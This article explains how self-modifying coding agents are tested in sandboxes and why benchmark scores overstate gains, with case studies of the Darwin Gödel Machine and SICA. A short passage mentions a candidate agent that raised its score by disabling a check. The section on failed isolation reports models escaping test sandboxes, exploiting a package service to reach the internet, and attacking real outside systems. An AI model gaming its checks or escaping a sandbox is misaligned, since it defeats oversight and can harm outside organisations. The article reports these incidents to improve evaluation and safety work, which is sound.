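# Testing self-modifications in sandboxes, and when test scores mislead about real performance

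## Why self-modifications are tested rather than proved

A self-modifying AI system changes parts of itself to do some job better. In most current designs, a language model writes the change, a program applies it to a copy of the system, and the copy works through a set of test problems. If the copy scores well enough, it replaces the original and the cycle repeats. The score therefore determines which changes are kept, but it can rise even when the system hasn't improved.

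Testing self-modifications predates language models by decades. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that generated, modified and tried out its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand, a job done by an automatic test in today's loops.

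### One turn of the loop

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in software. Its harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that determine what the model sees and can do. The version of the agent now in use is the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent solves 60 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with automatic scoring.

The proposer, usually a language model itself, reads the logs of the failed attempts. Many failed after the agent opened a very long file and lost track of what it was doing, so the proposer writes a tool that shows fifty lines of a file at a time and adds it to a copy of the agent. This copy, called the candidate, runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the live system, and solves 64 of the 100 tasks. An acceptance rule then determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent.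 The simplest rule is to keep the candidate if it scores higher. The incumbent solved 60 tasks, so the candidate replaces it, which is called a promotion, and the next proposal builds on the new incumbent. If the candidate had solved only 59 tasks, the incumbent would have stayed and the proposer would have tried something else.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, similarly divide the loop into a solver, a proposer and a "gate", their word for the acceptance rule. They point out that the gate not only filters candidates but also affects which ones are proposed later, because the proposer works from the history of earlier rounds.

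The new tool is a change to the harness, which Ren and colleagues distinguish from a change to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Harness changes are usually quicker to make and easier to undo, but new weights can improve performance on many kinds of task. A loop can also change the training procedure, and then it matters whether the candidate is the procedure or the weights it produced. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that lowers the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), trains a new set of weights and gets higher accuracy. A good test result supports adopting those weights, but it does not show that the lower learning rate is the better procedure, because another training run with the same setting could turn out differently. Showing that requires comparing scores over fresh runs.

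### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, which is a much stricter requirement than passing tests.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which works systematically through possible new programs and proofs about them. It is looking for one kind of theorem: that switching to the new program now brings higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. In the standard version, utility at time t is the expected sum of all rewards up to the end of the machine's life at time T:

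u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The theorem must also account for the computation used, including the proof search. Once the searcher finds such a theorem, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite anything, even the proof searcher.

A machine that leaves its code unchanged keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The utility of leaving the code alone includes that possibility, so an accepted rewrite must have higher utility than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber therefore calls accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

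The axioms have to describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what resources each action uses, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond, the initial software and the utility function, on top of ordinary mathematics and probability theory. Given these axioms, some proofs would be short. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. The machine only has to prove that the gain in utility exceeds the negligible loss from making the change, without calculating the size of the gain. Proof also has an advantage over trial when the goal is reward over a whole lifetime, because trying out one behaviour to the end uses up the lifetime, whereas a proof can show beforehand whether the behaviour is better.

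Schmidhuber acknowledged that even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over some good rewrites, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A realistic machine must also pass over rewrites whose proofs it cannot find with its limited time and memory. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs compute, but Schmidhuber answers that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a machine with a finite life meets a finite number of events.

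### Why language-model systems lack such proofs

A proof can be about expected values, so uncertainty alone does not rule one out. According to Wu and colleagues, the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof that a change to a complex learning system would require.

Formal proofs about software have become much easier to get. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, shows how much work they used to take with the example of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Language models now write such proofs well, and a conventional proof checker rejects the wrong ones, so nobody has to trust the model. But the checker only establishes that the proof fits the statement being proved. It will accept the proof even if that statement is a wrong description of the world or of what people want.

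A proof about the file-viewing tool would need axioms about the bugs that users will report, the code that contains them, and how a network with billions of weights reacts when its prompt mentions a new tool. Nobody has these axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), whose coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on benchmarks instead of proofs, note that a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues more broadly that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive strong guarantees.

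Checking a network's behaviour input by input, without a theory of how the network works, is infeasible in the worst case. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a checker that treats the model as a black box may have to query all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are already 10^50 texts of ten tokens. Checkers that exploit some structure in the inputs may avoid this problem. Agarwal and colleagues pursue that route by approximating a one-layer model with a simpler kind of machine, but current coding agents are far more complex than a one-layer model.

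A proof also needs a formal statement of the goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations of ordinary language into formal specifications tend to be well-formed but wrong in meaning, so a proof built on them can give false assurance. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that even with a proof, someone must still show that the formal model matches the world. Evidence for that match would have to come from observation, so testing would still be needed.

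These objections don't apply to some self-modifications. Donaldson notes that the software that runs a language model has an unusually clean specification, because the model's computation of the next token is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A faster version of that software could come with a proof that it still computes the same function, and Donaldson has begun a project to build serving software with such guarantees. Much like Schmidhuber's subroutine, the new version would produce the same output more efficiently. But a new prompt or tool is meant to change the output, so this kind of proof can't be used for it.

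### What a test estimates

A test puts an estimate in the place of the proof. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, define the quantity that it estimates. Let Q be a population of tasks, say all bug reports of a certain kind, from which the benchmark is a sample. Let s(A, W) be the score, between 0 and 1, of system A on a random task W from Q, with any randomness in the run counted as part of W. The true performance of A is its expected score over the population:

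V(A) = E[ s(A, W) ]

The real gain from replacing incumbent A with candidate B is V(B) − V(A). A false promotion occurs when the loop promotes B even though this gain is zero or negative. Nobody observes V directly, so the loop has to rely on the average score over the n tasks in the test.

This target is less ambitious than Schmidhuber's, because V(B) measures how well the candidate does at the tasks but not how it will later modify itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own acceptance rule, which replaces the proof with a statistical test. The rule doesn't compare whole futures, so they don't claim that it finds a global optimum.

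How far off can the average be? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If every task is pass or fail, the tasks are independent and the true pass rate is p, then the measured pass rate varies from one draw of tasks to the next with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For the incumbent above, with p at about 0.60 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 60 is consistent with a true pass rate from about 50% to 70%. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the standard error of the difference between them. If their results correlate at 0.5, it is about 5 points, against about 7 for two separate sets of tasks. The candidate's four-point lead is still smaller than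 one standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to one point for a single 60% score takes 2,400 tasks.

Running the same tasks repeatedly averages out the model's own randomness, but not the luck in which tasks the test contains. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited repeats would remove only two thirds of the variance in the score.

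The formula predicts the spread of real scores well. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, took the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 software projects, and repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the formula gives 7.2 for a pass rate of 70% and 7.9 for 50%. The formula is less accurate when tasks resemble one another. When all 40 tasks came from two projects, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points, so they measured performance about as precisely as 26 random tasks would.

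The formula is also less reliable on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that 95% intervals built on it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. An agent that solves 20 tasks out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, which implies that its true success rate is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend as one alternative, would run from about 84% to 100%.

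Errors of this size can cause a loop that keeps whatever scores higher to accept worse versions. Gao and colleagues found that, on average across three benchmarks and two models, 45.59% of the updates accepted under that rule were inferior. The damage was smaller than this percentage suggests. The largest fall from an earlier high averaged about 5 points, in experiments where the best acceptance rule gained almost 25. The standard error also assumes a single candidate fixed before the test, so it doesn't account for the selection bias added by picking the best of several scores.

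### From the measured gain to the gain that is wanted

Even an exact value of V(B) − V(A) may not be what the users of a coding agent care about. They want better software in their own projects. The distance between the measured gain and the wanted gain splits into three differences:

measured gain − wanted gain
= (gain on the test sample − gain over its task population)
+ (gain over that population − gain in real use)
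+ (gain in real use by the score − gain in real use by the goal)

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds whenever the goal can be put on the same scale as the score and the reported score is the one the test produced.

A test score can mislead in three ways. First, the particular tasks in the test may favour the candidate more than the task population does on average, a difference called the optimism gap. Second, the benchmark may contain a different kind of task from the kind the system meets in real use. Third, the scorer may reward something other than what people want, as when a bug fix passes every automatic check but leaves the code unreadable.

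Some invented numbers show how the differences add up. The file-viewing tool gained 4 points on the test. Suppose it would gain 2 points over all bug reports of that kind, but only 0.5 at a company whose files are mostly short. Suppose also that the company's engineers, judging the fixes themselves, would find the agent 1 point worse than before. The test would then overstate the gain that matters to the company by 5 points, with 2 coming from the sample, 1.5 from the choice of population and 1.5 from the score. Any of these differences can also be negative, so a test can also understate the gain.

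Adding test tasks shrinks only the optimism gap. A benchmark of a million bugs in short files would still reveal little about performance on long files, and a scorer that doesn't measure readability still won't measure it with more tasks. Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, applies to this mismatch between score and goal. Wu and colleagues limit their statistical guarantee in the same way. Random draws from a fixed pool of images can support a claim about accuracy on that pool, but not on images from outside it.

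In practice, benchmarks with more tasks tend to be less realistic. Bowyer and colleagues argue that large benchmarks, with up to thousands of questions, mostly fail to represent what people use language models for. The specialised tests that come closer often have only tens or hundreds of tasks, because good tasks are expensive to make. One set of 510 labelled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million. A team that switches from a large general benchmark to a small realistic one may therefore get tasks that are closer to real use but a larger standard error.

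## What a sandbox test is and what it shows

A sandbox restricts which code a model can run and whether the results can affect anything outside, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. Testing a candidate in a sandbox keeps a faulty one, such as an agent that deletes files or never stops, away from anything valuable. The test is scored to predict how the candidate will perform in use. Some systems skip the separate test. Ren and colleagues describe one, Live-SWE-agent, that extends its own harness while solving a task, so it first tries each new tool on the task itself.

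### Why containment and prediction pull apart

The simplest way to contain a candidate is to remove whatever it could damage. A sealed sandbox has no users, private data or open network, and each removal makes it less like the agent's real workplace. At a real company, a coding agent might look up the documentation of an unfamiliar library, find that a colleague has changed the same file, or get a request so vague that it should ask for clarification. If none of this happens in the sandbox, a candidate that would handle it badly scores as well as one that would handle it well. The loop can also miss real improvements. For example, a tool for searching online documentation doesn't work without internet access, so adding it doesn't raise a candidate's score.

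A time limit can distort a sandbox test's score. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) stopped their agent after five minutes on any task. They suspect the limit lowered its first scores, especially on long tasks, and they report much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. Under a looser limit, the same changes to the agent might have raised its score less.

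### What the copy needs

The candidate needs its own copy of the files, so that a bad edit damages only the copy. The released code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent built by Zhang, Hu and their colleagues, uses Docker containers, which are packaged environments separated from the rest of the computer. Zhang and colleagues warn users that model-written code may behave destructively even if overtly malicious behaviour is very unlikely.

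Limits on time and spending stop an agent that gets stuck. Robeyns and colleagues limited each problem to 300 seconds and $10. A second language model also checked the agent every 30 seconds and could send it a message or, in serious cases, cancel the run.

Network access also needs to be restricted, but a coding agent usually needs some connection because its language model runs on the provider's servers. Agents also need to install software to run the programs they are fixing. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a command line with no internet access but with a local copy of common Linux and Python packages (a mirror).

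Finally, a sandbox test needs a record of every change and a way to go back to earlier versions. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, the record exposed a candidate that had raised its score by disabling a check. Going back is easy if the system keeps its old versions, but it restores only the code. It can't undo an email the agent has sent or retrieve a file that strangers have downloaded, so keeping old versions doesn't make it safe to leave the network open.

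### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a single agent that had a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model, this agent solved 20.0% of the test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. The system keeps an archive of all its working agents and tries to add one more in each iteration.

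An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent has solved a share a of its tasks and already has n children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight, w, divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.50, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the first agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be selected. The formula therefore favours good agents that the system hasn't explored much, and every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

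The next step is the self-edit. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then describes one improvement in the form of a bug report. It is instructed to propose a change that would help with any software project. The parent then makes the change to a copy of its own code. For its diagnosis, o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees while solving it. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits and found no sign of answers written into the code. Still, these are search tasks, meaning the proposer can learn from their results, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a good score on tasks it has never seen.

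The system then checks that the copy still runs and can still edit code. In the SWE-bench run, only 41 of the 80 new agents passed. The system discards the rest because an agent that can't edit code can't fix bugs or modify itself.

The check is part of the first of three test stages. The costs below assume Zhang and colleagues' rate of $350 for 60 tasks, and the standard errors assume an agent that solves half the tasks.

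| Tasks in total | Which agents take them | Cost so far | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | every new agent | about $58 | 15.8 points |
| 60 | those that can still edit code | $350 | 6.5 points |
| 200 | those that solve over 40% of the 60 and rank in the archive's top two | about $1,170 | 3.5 points |

Running all 80 new agents on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. With staging, the whole run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

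The drawback is that scores are noisier at the points where the system makes its decisions. An agent with a true success rate of 45% has roughly a one in four chance of missing the 40% mark on 60 tasks, and an agent with a true rate of 35% has about a one in six chance of passing it. Part of the luck carries over, because the first 60 tasks count again in the final 200. If luck added six points to an agent's score on the 60, it still adds 1.8 points to the score on the 200.

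The mix of tasks also changes between stages. Of the first 60 tasks, 35 come from the web framework Django and 25 from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The full 200 contain 153 Django tasks, the same 25 from Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. The score of an agent that is unusually good at Sphinx tasks would fall at the last stage even if the agent had not become worse. And since all 200 tasks come from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, they measure performance on other software less well than 200 tasks drawn from all 12 would.

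At the end of the iteration, the new agent enters the archive with its score. It doesn't have to beat its parent or any other agent. No agent replaces the others during the search, and someone picks the best one only at the end. A lucky score gives an agent more chances to become a parent, but the other agents remain available. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, because those rules are outside the code they may edit.

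### What the search found

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. It could view specific lines of a file, replace a single piece of text without overwriting the file, and try again if its first attempt changed nothing except tests. It also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose between them. The best openly available agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025 was designed by hand. It solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same language model.

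Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments in which parts of the system are removed. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so better agents never got to use their skills on the next modification. That version reached 39.0%. The other version had no archive and always modified its latest working version. It reached only 23.0%. It kept the latest agent even if that agent was worse than the one before, so a single bad edit could harm all the later ones. Its score therefore doesn't show how well the ordinary loop works, in which a candidate replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher.

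These comparisons use the same number of iterations, but each ablation cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. Part of the difference in cost probably arises because 51.3% of new agents passed the first check in the full system, against 32.5% in both ablations, and each agent that passes takes 50 more tests. The SWE-bench scores also come from only one run of each version. On Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If SWE-bench runs vary by a similar amount, luck is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap.

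### Transfer to other models and another benchmark

A harness tuned to one language model might work well only with that model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the original agent and the best SWE-bench agent with other models. With o3-mini, the score on the 200 tasks rose from 23.0% for the original agent to 33.0% for the best one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than with the model used in the search.

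The results are much less encouraging on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, most of which can be solved in a single file. The search there used o3-mini and raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%, a smaller gain than on the 50 tasks used during the search. The same edits raised the score only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would take thousands of tasks to distinguish gains of about one point from chance, and the edits seem to have mostly helped o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models.

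Moving an agent from one benchmark to the other is a harder test, because the search never used the new tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. That is close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot itself, and it is the best evidence in the experiment that the search found improvements that generalize beyond one benchmark. In the other direction, the best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. This difference could be due to chance, because 4.5 points is only about one and a half standard errors on 200 tasks.

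In another test, the search used only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent developed on all of them.

All of these tests compare benchmark scores with other benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues never used the agents for real software development, so the experiment can't show how well the sandbox scores would predict performance there.

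The results also date from 2025 models. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several newer agents that solve more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Live-SWE-agent, for example, went from 70.6% to 75.4% by making its own tools. An agent that starts at 20% with a crude editor has far more to gain from a better harness than one that starts at 70%, so the 30-point gain is a poor guide to what such a search would achieve now. Smaller gains are also harder to measure, since random variation on 60 tasks could easily hide a true gain of five points.

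### The simpler loop of SICA

The system that Robeyns and colleagues built, called SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), also stores every version with its results. It differs in who makes the next edit: the best version so far always gets the job. "Best" refers to a mixture of success, cost and speed, which for each task is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s)

Cost counts only up to $10 and time only up to 300 seconds, and running out of time halves the result. Oddly, these weights give about 0.5 both to an agent that gives up immediately at almost no cost and to one that solves the task but uses nearly all of the money and time.

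Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, SICA went from 17% to a high of 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A rise of 36 points is far too large to be chance, but the scores didn't rise steadily. The last five versions scored 44%, 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, so we can't tell whether the version that scored 53% was better than the one that scored 51%, and even the fall to 27% may be partly due to chance.

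SICA improved much less on mathematics and science questions. The reasoning model inside it scores 87% and 79% on the two question sets by itself, while the complete agent started with an average of 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude additions to the harness can interrupt the model's reasoning and make the results worse.

They also noticed that when the first suggestion was poor, later ones tended to be variations on it. One purpose of the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is to guard against this by letting the next edit start from a different branch. Two ancestors of its best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that always builds on the top scorer would have passed over them. When Zhang and colleagues ran their system with that rule, as an imitation of SICA, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%. They again ran each version only once, and the imitation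 didn't include SICA's weights for cost and speed.

### When the isolation fails

A sandbox contains a candidate only if its isolation works, and in 2026 the isolation of several sandboxes failed. The failures happened in tests of cybersecurity skills, not of self-modification, but both kinds of test depend on the same isolation. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. In each test, the model was told to break into a fictional target and that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

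Nobody at Anthropic or at the outside company that built the tests knew about the connection. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), lists some checks that could have revealed it earlier, such as trying every route to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs while they ran. Anthropic later found the incidents in stored transcripts, but its first search, through about 141,000 test runs, missed a group of transcripts, and the fourth incident was discovered only in August.

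Isolation can also fail without a configuration error. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models reached the internet by exploiting an internal service they used to install software packages. Like the package mirror in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the service was needed for the tasks but gave the models another target to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour from their agents, but those agents ran on much weaker models. A container that was adequate for them may not be enough for a loop built on a current model.

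Anthropic at first thought its models had attacked real systems in these incidents because they mistook the systems for part of the simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. It then rebuilt one of the scenarios as an actual simulation and tested newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems, and it sees designing tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem.

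## Why the best score among candidates overstates the gain

Even a secure sandbox with realistic tasks produces scores that partly depend on luck. When a loop tests several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to keep a lucky one, so the winner's score is on average higher than its true performance. This error is called selection bias, or the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Smith and Winkler (2006) called it the optimizer's curse and showed that it arises even if every estimate is unbiased. Sun and colleagues point out that it would occur even if the loop used fresh tasks in every round.

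### Where the bias comes from

Candidate i has a measured score X_i = V_i + e_i, where V_i is its true performance and e_i is noise that averages zero. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the highest true performance. X_w can't be lower than X_b, and V_b can't be lower than V_w, so

E[X_w] ≥ E[X_b] = V_b ≥ E[V_w]

The winner's expected score is at least as high as its expected true performance, even if the noise isn't normally distributed or independent between candidates. The two are equal only if the truly best candidate always gets the highest score.

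*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) traces the bias observation by observation for candidates with equal true performance. When candidates are tied for the lead in a pass/fail test, the highest total rises if any of them passes the next task. The highest total therefore grows slightly faster on average than the total of any candidate chosen in advance, and these small excesses add up to the whole bias.

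### Eighty candidates with no improvement

Suppose a loop tests 80 candidates on 50 tasks each, and all of them truly solve 30% of tasks, exactly like the incumbent. Each score has a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 80 scores is on average 2.43 standard errors above the mean:

30 + 2.43 × 6.5 ≈ 46

The loop would report a gain of about 16 points even though nothing had improved. Someone who looked only at the winner might find it convincing, because the gain is about two and a half standard errors.

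The expected best score depends on the number of candidates and the number of tasks:

| Candidates, all truly at 30% | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.5% | 32.7% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| 80 | 45.7% | 37.9% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 51.0% | 40.5% | 35.3% |

Testing each candidate on four times as many tasks halves the overstatement. Cutting the number of candidates from 80 to 10 reduces it by a bit more than a third, but also gives the loop fewer chances to find a real improvement.

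In practice, candidates usually attempt the same tasks. An easy set raises all their scores together, which doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the errors of any two candidates correlate at 0.5, the expected best score in the example falls from 46% to about 41%.

A lucky score can also block later improvements. Suppose the loop records the winner's 46% and requires the next candidate to beat it. A candidate that truly solves 40% of tasks, ten points above the winner's true rate, has only about a one in six chance of scoring above 46% on 50 tasks. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks would remove this obstacle.

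### Estimating how much of a score is luck

How much of a high score is luck depends on how much the candidates really differ. If true performance and noise are independent and both normal, the expected true performance of a candidate with score X is

E[V | X] = μ + σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²) × (X − μ)

Here μ is the candidates' average true performance, σ_V² is the variance of their true performance, and σ_e² is the noise variance (the squared standard error). The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Under the formula, that share of a candidate's lead over the average counts as real and the rest as luck.

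The winner scored 46% on 50 tasks, where μ is 30 and σ_e is 6.5. If the candidates' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the fraction is 25 / (25 + 42) = 0.37, and the estimate is 30 + 0.37 × 16 = 36%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate rises to 41%. If all the candidates have the same true success rate, the estimate is 30%.

We don't need to correct these estimates further for having picked the winner. If the candidates are independent and we know μ and both variances, the other scores add no information about a candidate once we know its own score. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustments of this kind.

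A loop can estimate σ_V² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores. The scores of SICA's last five versions averaged 44% and had a variance of about 105, of which noise accounts for about 49. That leaves 56 for real differences, which is a fraction of 0.53 of the total, so the estimate for the version that scored 53% is about 49%. This estimate is rough because it uses only five scores, one of them an outlier at 27%.

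True performance may not follow a normal distribution. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines a correction that works without knowing its distribution:

E[V | X] = X + σ_e² × d/dX log p(X)

In this formula, p(X) is the density of all the observed scores. Among the top scores, higher values are usually rarer, so the derivative is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the same result as the shrinkage formula above. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetics, where researchers measure the effects of many genetic variants and tend to overestimate the largest. A loop with a few dozen candidates has too few scores to estimate p(X) well near the top, where the winner is.

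### The drop on Polyglot

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot search, Zhang and colleagues selected agents by their scores on 50 tasks. On those tasks, the score rose from 14.0% for the starting agent to 38.0% for the best one, a gain of 24.0 points. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points.

The full benchmark's 225 tasks include the 50 selection tasks, so this comparison understates the drop. If the best agent again solved 19 of those 50, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%. The starting agent solved about 14% of each group, so the gain on tasks outside the selection set was about 14 points.

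Selection bias could easily explain a drop of this size. An agent took the 50 tasks only if it had first solved more than 40% of a separate set of ten. If all 80 agents had a true success rate of 30%, only about 12 would pass. The best of those 12 agents' scores on the 50 tasks would still average about 41%, which is 11 points above their true rate. The real agents differed in ability, which makes the expected bias smaller.

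The other 175 tasks may also have been harder, but they would have to be harder specifically for the improved agent, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 50 tasks at random and the starting agent did equally well on both groups. Another possible cause is that the proposer learned from failures on the selection tasks, so some of its edits may have suited those tasks in particular.

Most of the gain is real, since 16.5 points on the full benchmark is about four standard errors. Selection bias and the other possible causes together account for at most 10 of the original 24 points.

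Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the bias. The three Polyglot runs had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, but each run's result was its best score, so all three results are probably too high. The best of many scores also varies less than a single score. In the example of 80 equal candidates, the best score would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, even though it is 16 points too high on average.

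### Whether the winner is still a good choice

A loop could tolerate exaggerated scores if it still picked good candidates. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give results for a choice among three options with equally spaced true values. The correction was necessary because a simulation error in the original paper had made the bias look too small. With a gap of one standard error between neighbouring options, the overstatement was 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22. Converted to a test with a standard error of 6.5 points, the corrected results are:

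| True gap between neighbouring candidates | Chance of picking the best | Average overstatement of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 33% | 5.5 points |
| 2.6 points | 50% | 5.1 points |
| 6.5 points | 73% | 3.5 points |
| 13 points | 92% | 1.4 points |
| 19 points | 98% | 0.5 points |

With gaps of 6.5 points, the winner is on average only about 2 points worse than the best candidate and about 4.5 points better than one picked at random. When the candidates are nearly equal, the loop often picks the wrong one, but its choice is only slightly worse than the best. This is also when the highest score overstates the gain most. The highest score is therefore useful for choosing which candidate to keep, but unreliable as an estimate of how much that candidate improves on the incumbent.

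Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found much the same with small statistical classifiers. They tried many settings of a classifier and kept those with the lowest error on a validation set, which is data reserved for this choice. Over 100 validation sets of 64 examples each, the method "normally performs well", but the winning settings scored much better than they really performed, and some choices were poor. Poor choices were rarer with 256 examples. Cawley and Talbot argue that low noise matters at least as much as a lack of bias when choosing a model. A test that scores every candidate five points too low still ranks them correctly, whereas a noisy test may not.

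A search that adjusts many settings can also make a worse choice than one that adjusts few. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one shared scale for all inputs to a version with a separate scale for each. The flexible version can copy the simple one by making all the scales equal, so with perfect selection it would never do worse. It had the better selection score on 11 of 13 data sets, but made more errors on new data in 10 of them. On a heart disease data set, its error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. A coding agent that edits its own program has even more freedom. However, a language model usually proposes an edit for a reason, whereas a numerical search can fit its settings to pure noise.

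The ranking can also mislead if candidates are tested on different numbers of tasks, as they are in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Suppose one candidate scores 46% on 50 tasks and another scores 42% on 200. If candidates' true scores average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the shrinkage formula gives 36% for the first and 38% for the second, so the second is probably better despite its lower test score.

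Comparing two search methods by their best scores favours the method that tests more candidates, though often only slightly. On SWE-bench, the full Darwin Gödel Machine had about 41 agents that passed the first check, compared with 26 when the original agent made all the edits. If all the agents were equally good, the larger number would raise the expected best score on 60 tasks by about one point, far less than the actual gap of 11 points.

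### Correcting the reported gain

The simplest correction is to retest the winner and the incumbent on tasks that weren't used to choose the winner. In the 80-candidate example, the search takes 4,000 test runs, and testing both agents on 200 fresh tasks adds only 400. The reported gain should use only the fresh scores, because averaging in the old ones would bring back part of the bias.

Cawley and Talbot chose a classifier's settings using all the data and then estimated its error on parts of the same data. The estimated error rates were too low on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, compared with a procedure that kept the test data out of the choice. The classifier had only two settings to adjust, but the bias was often as large as the differences between competing methods.

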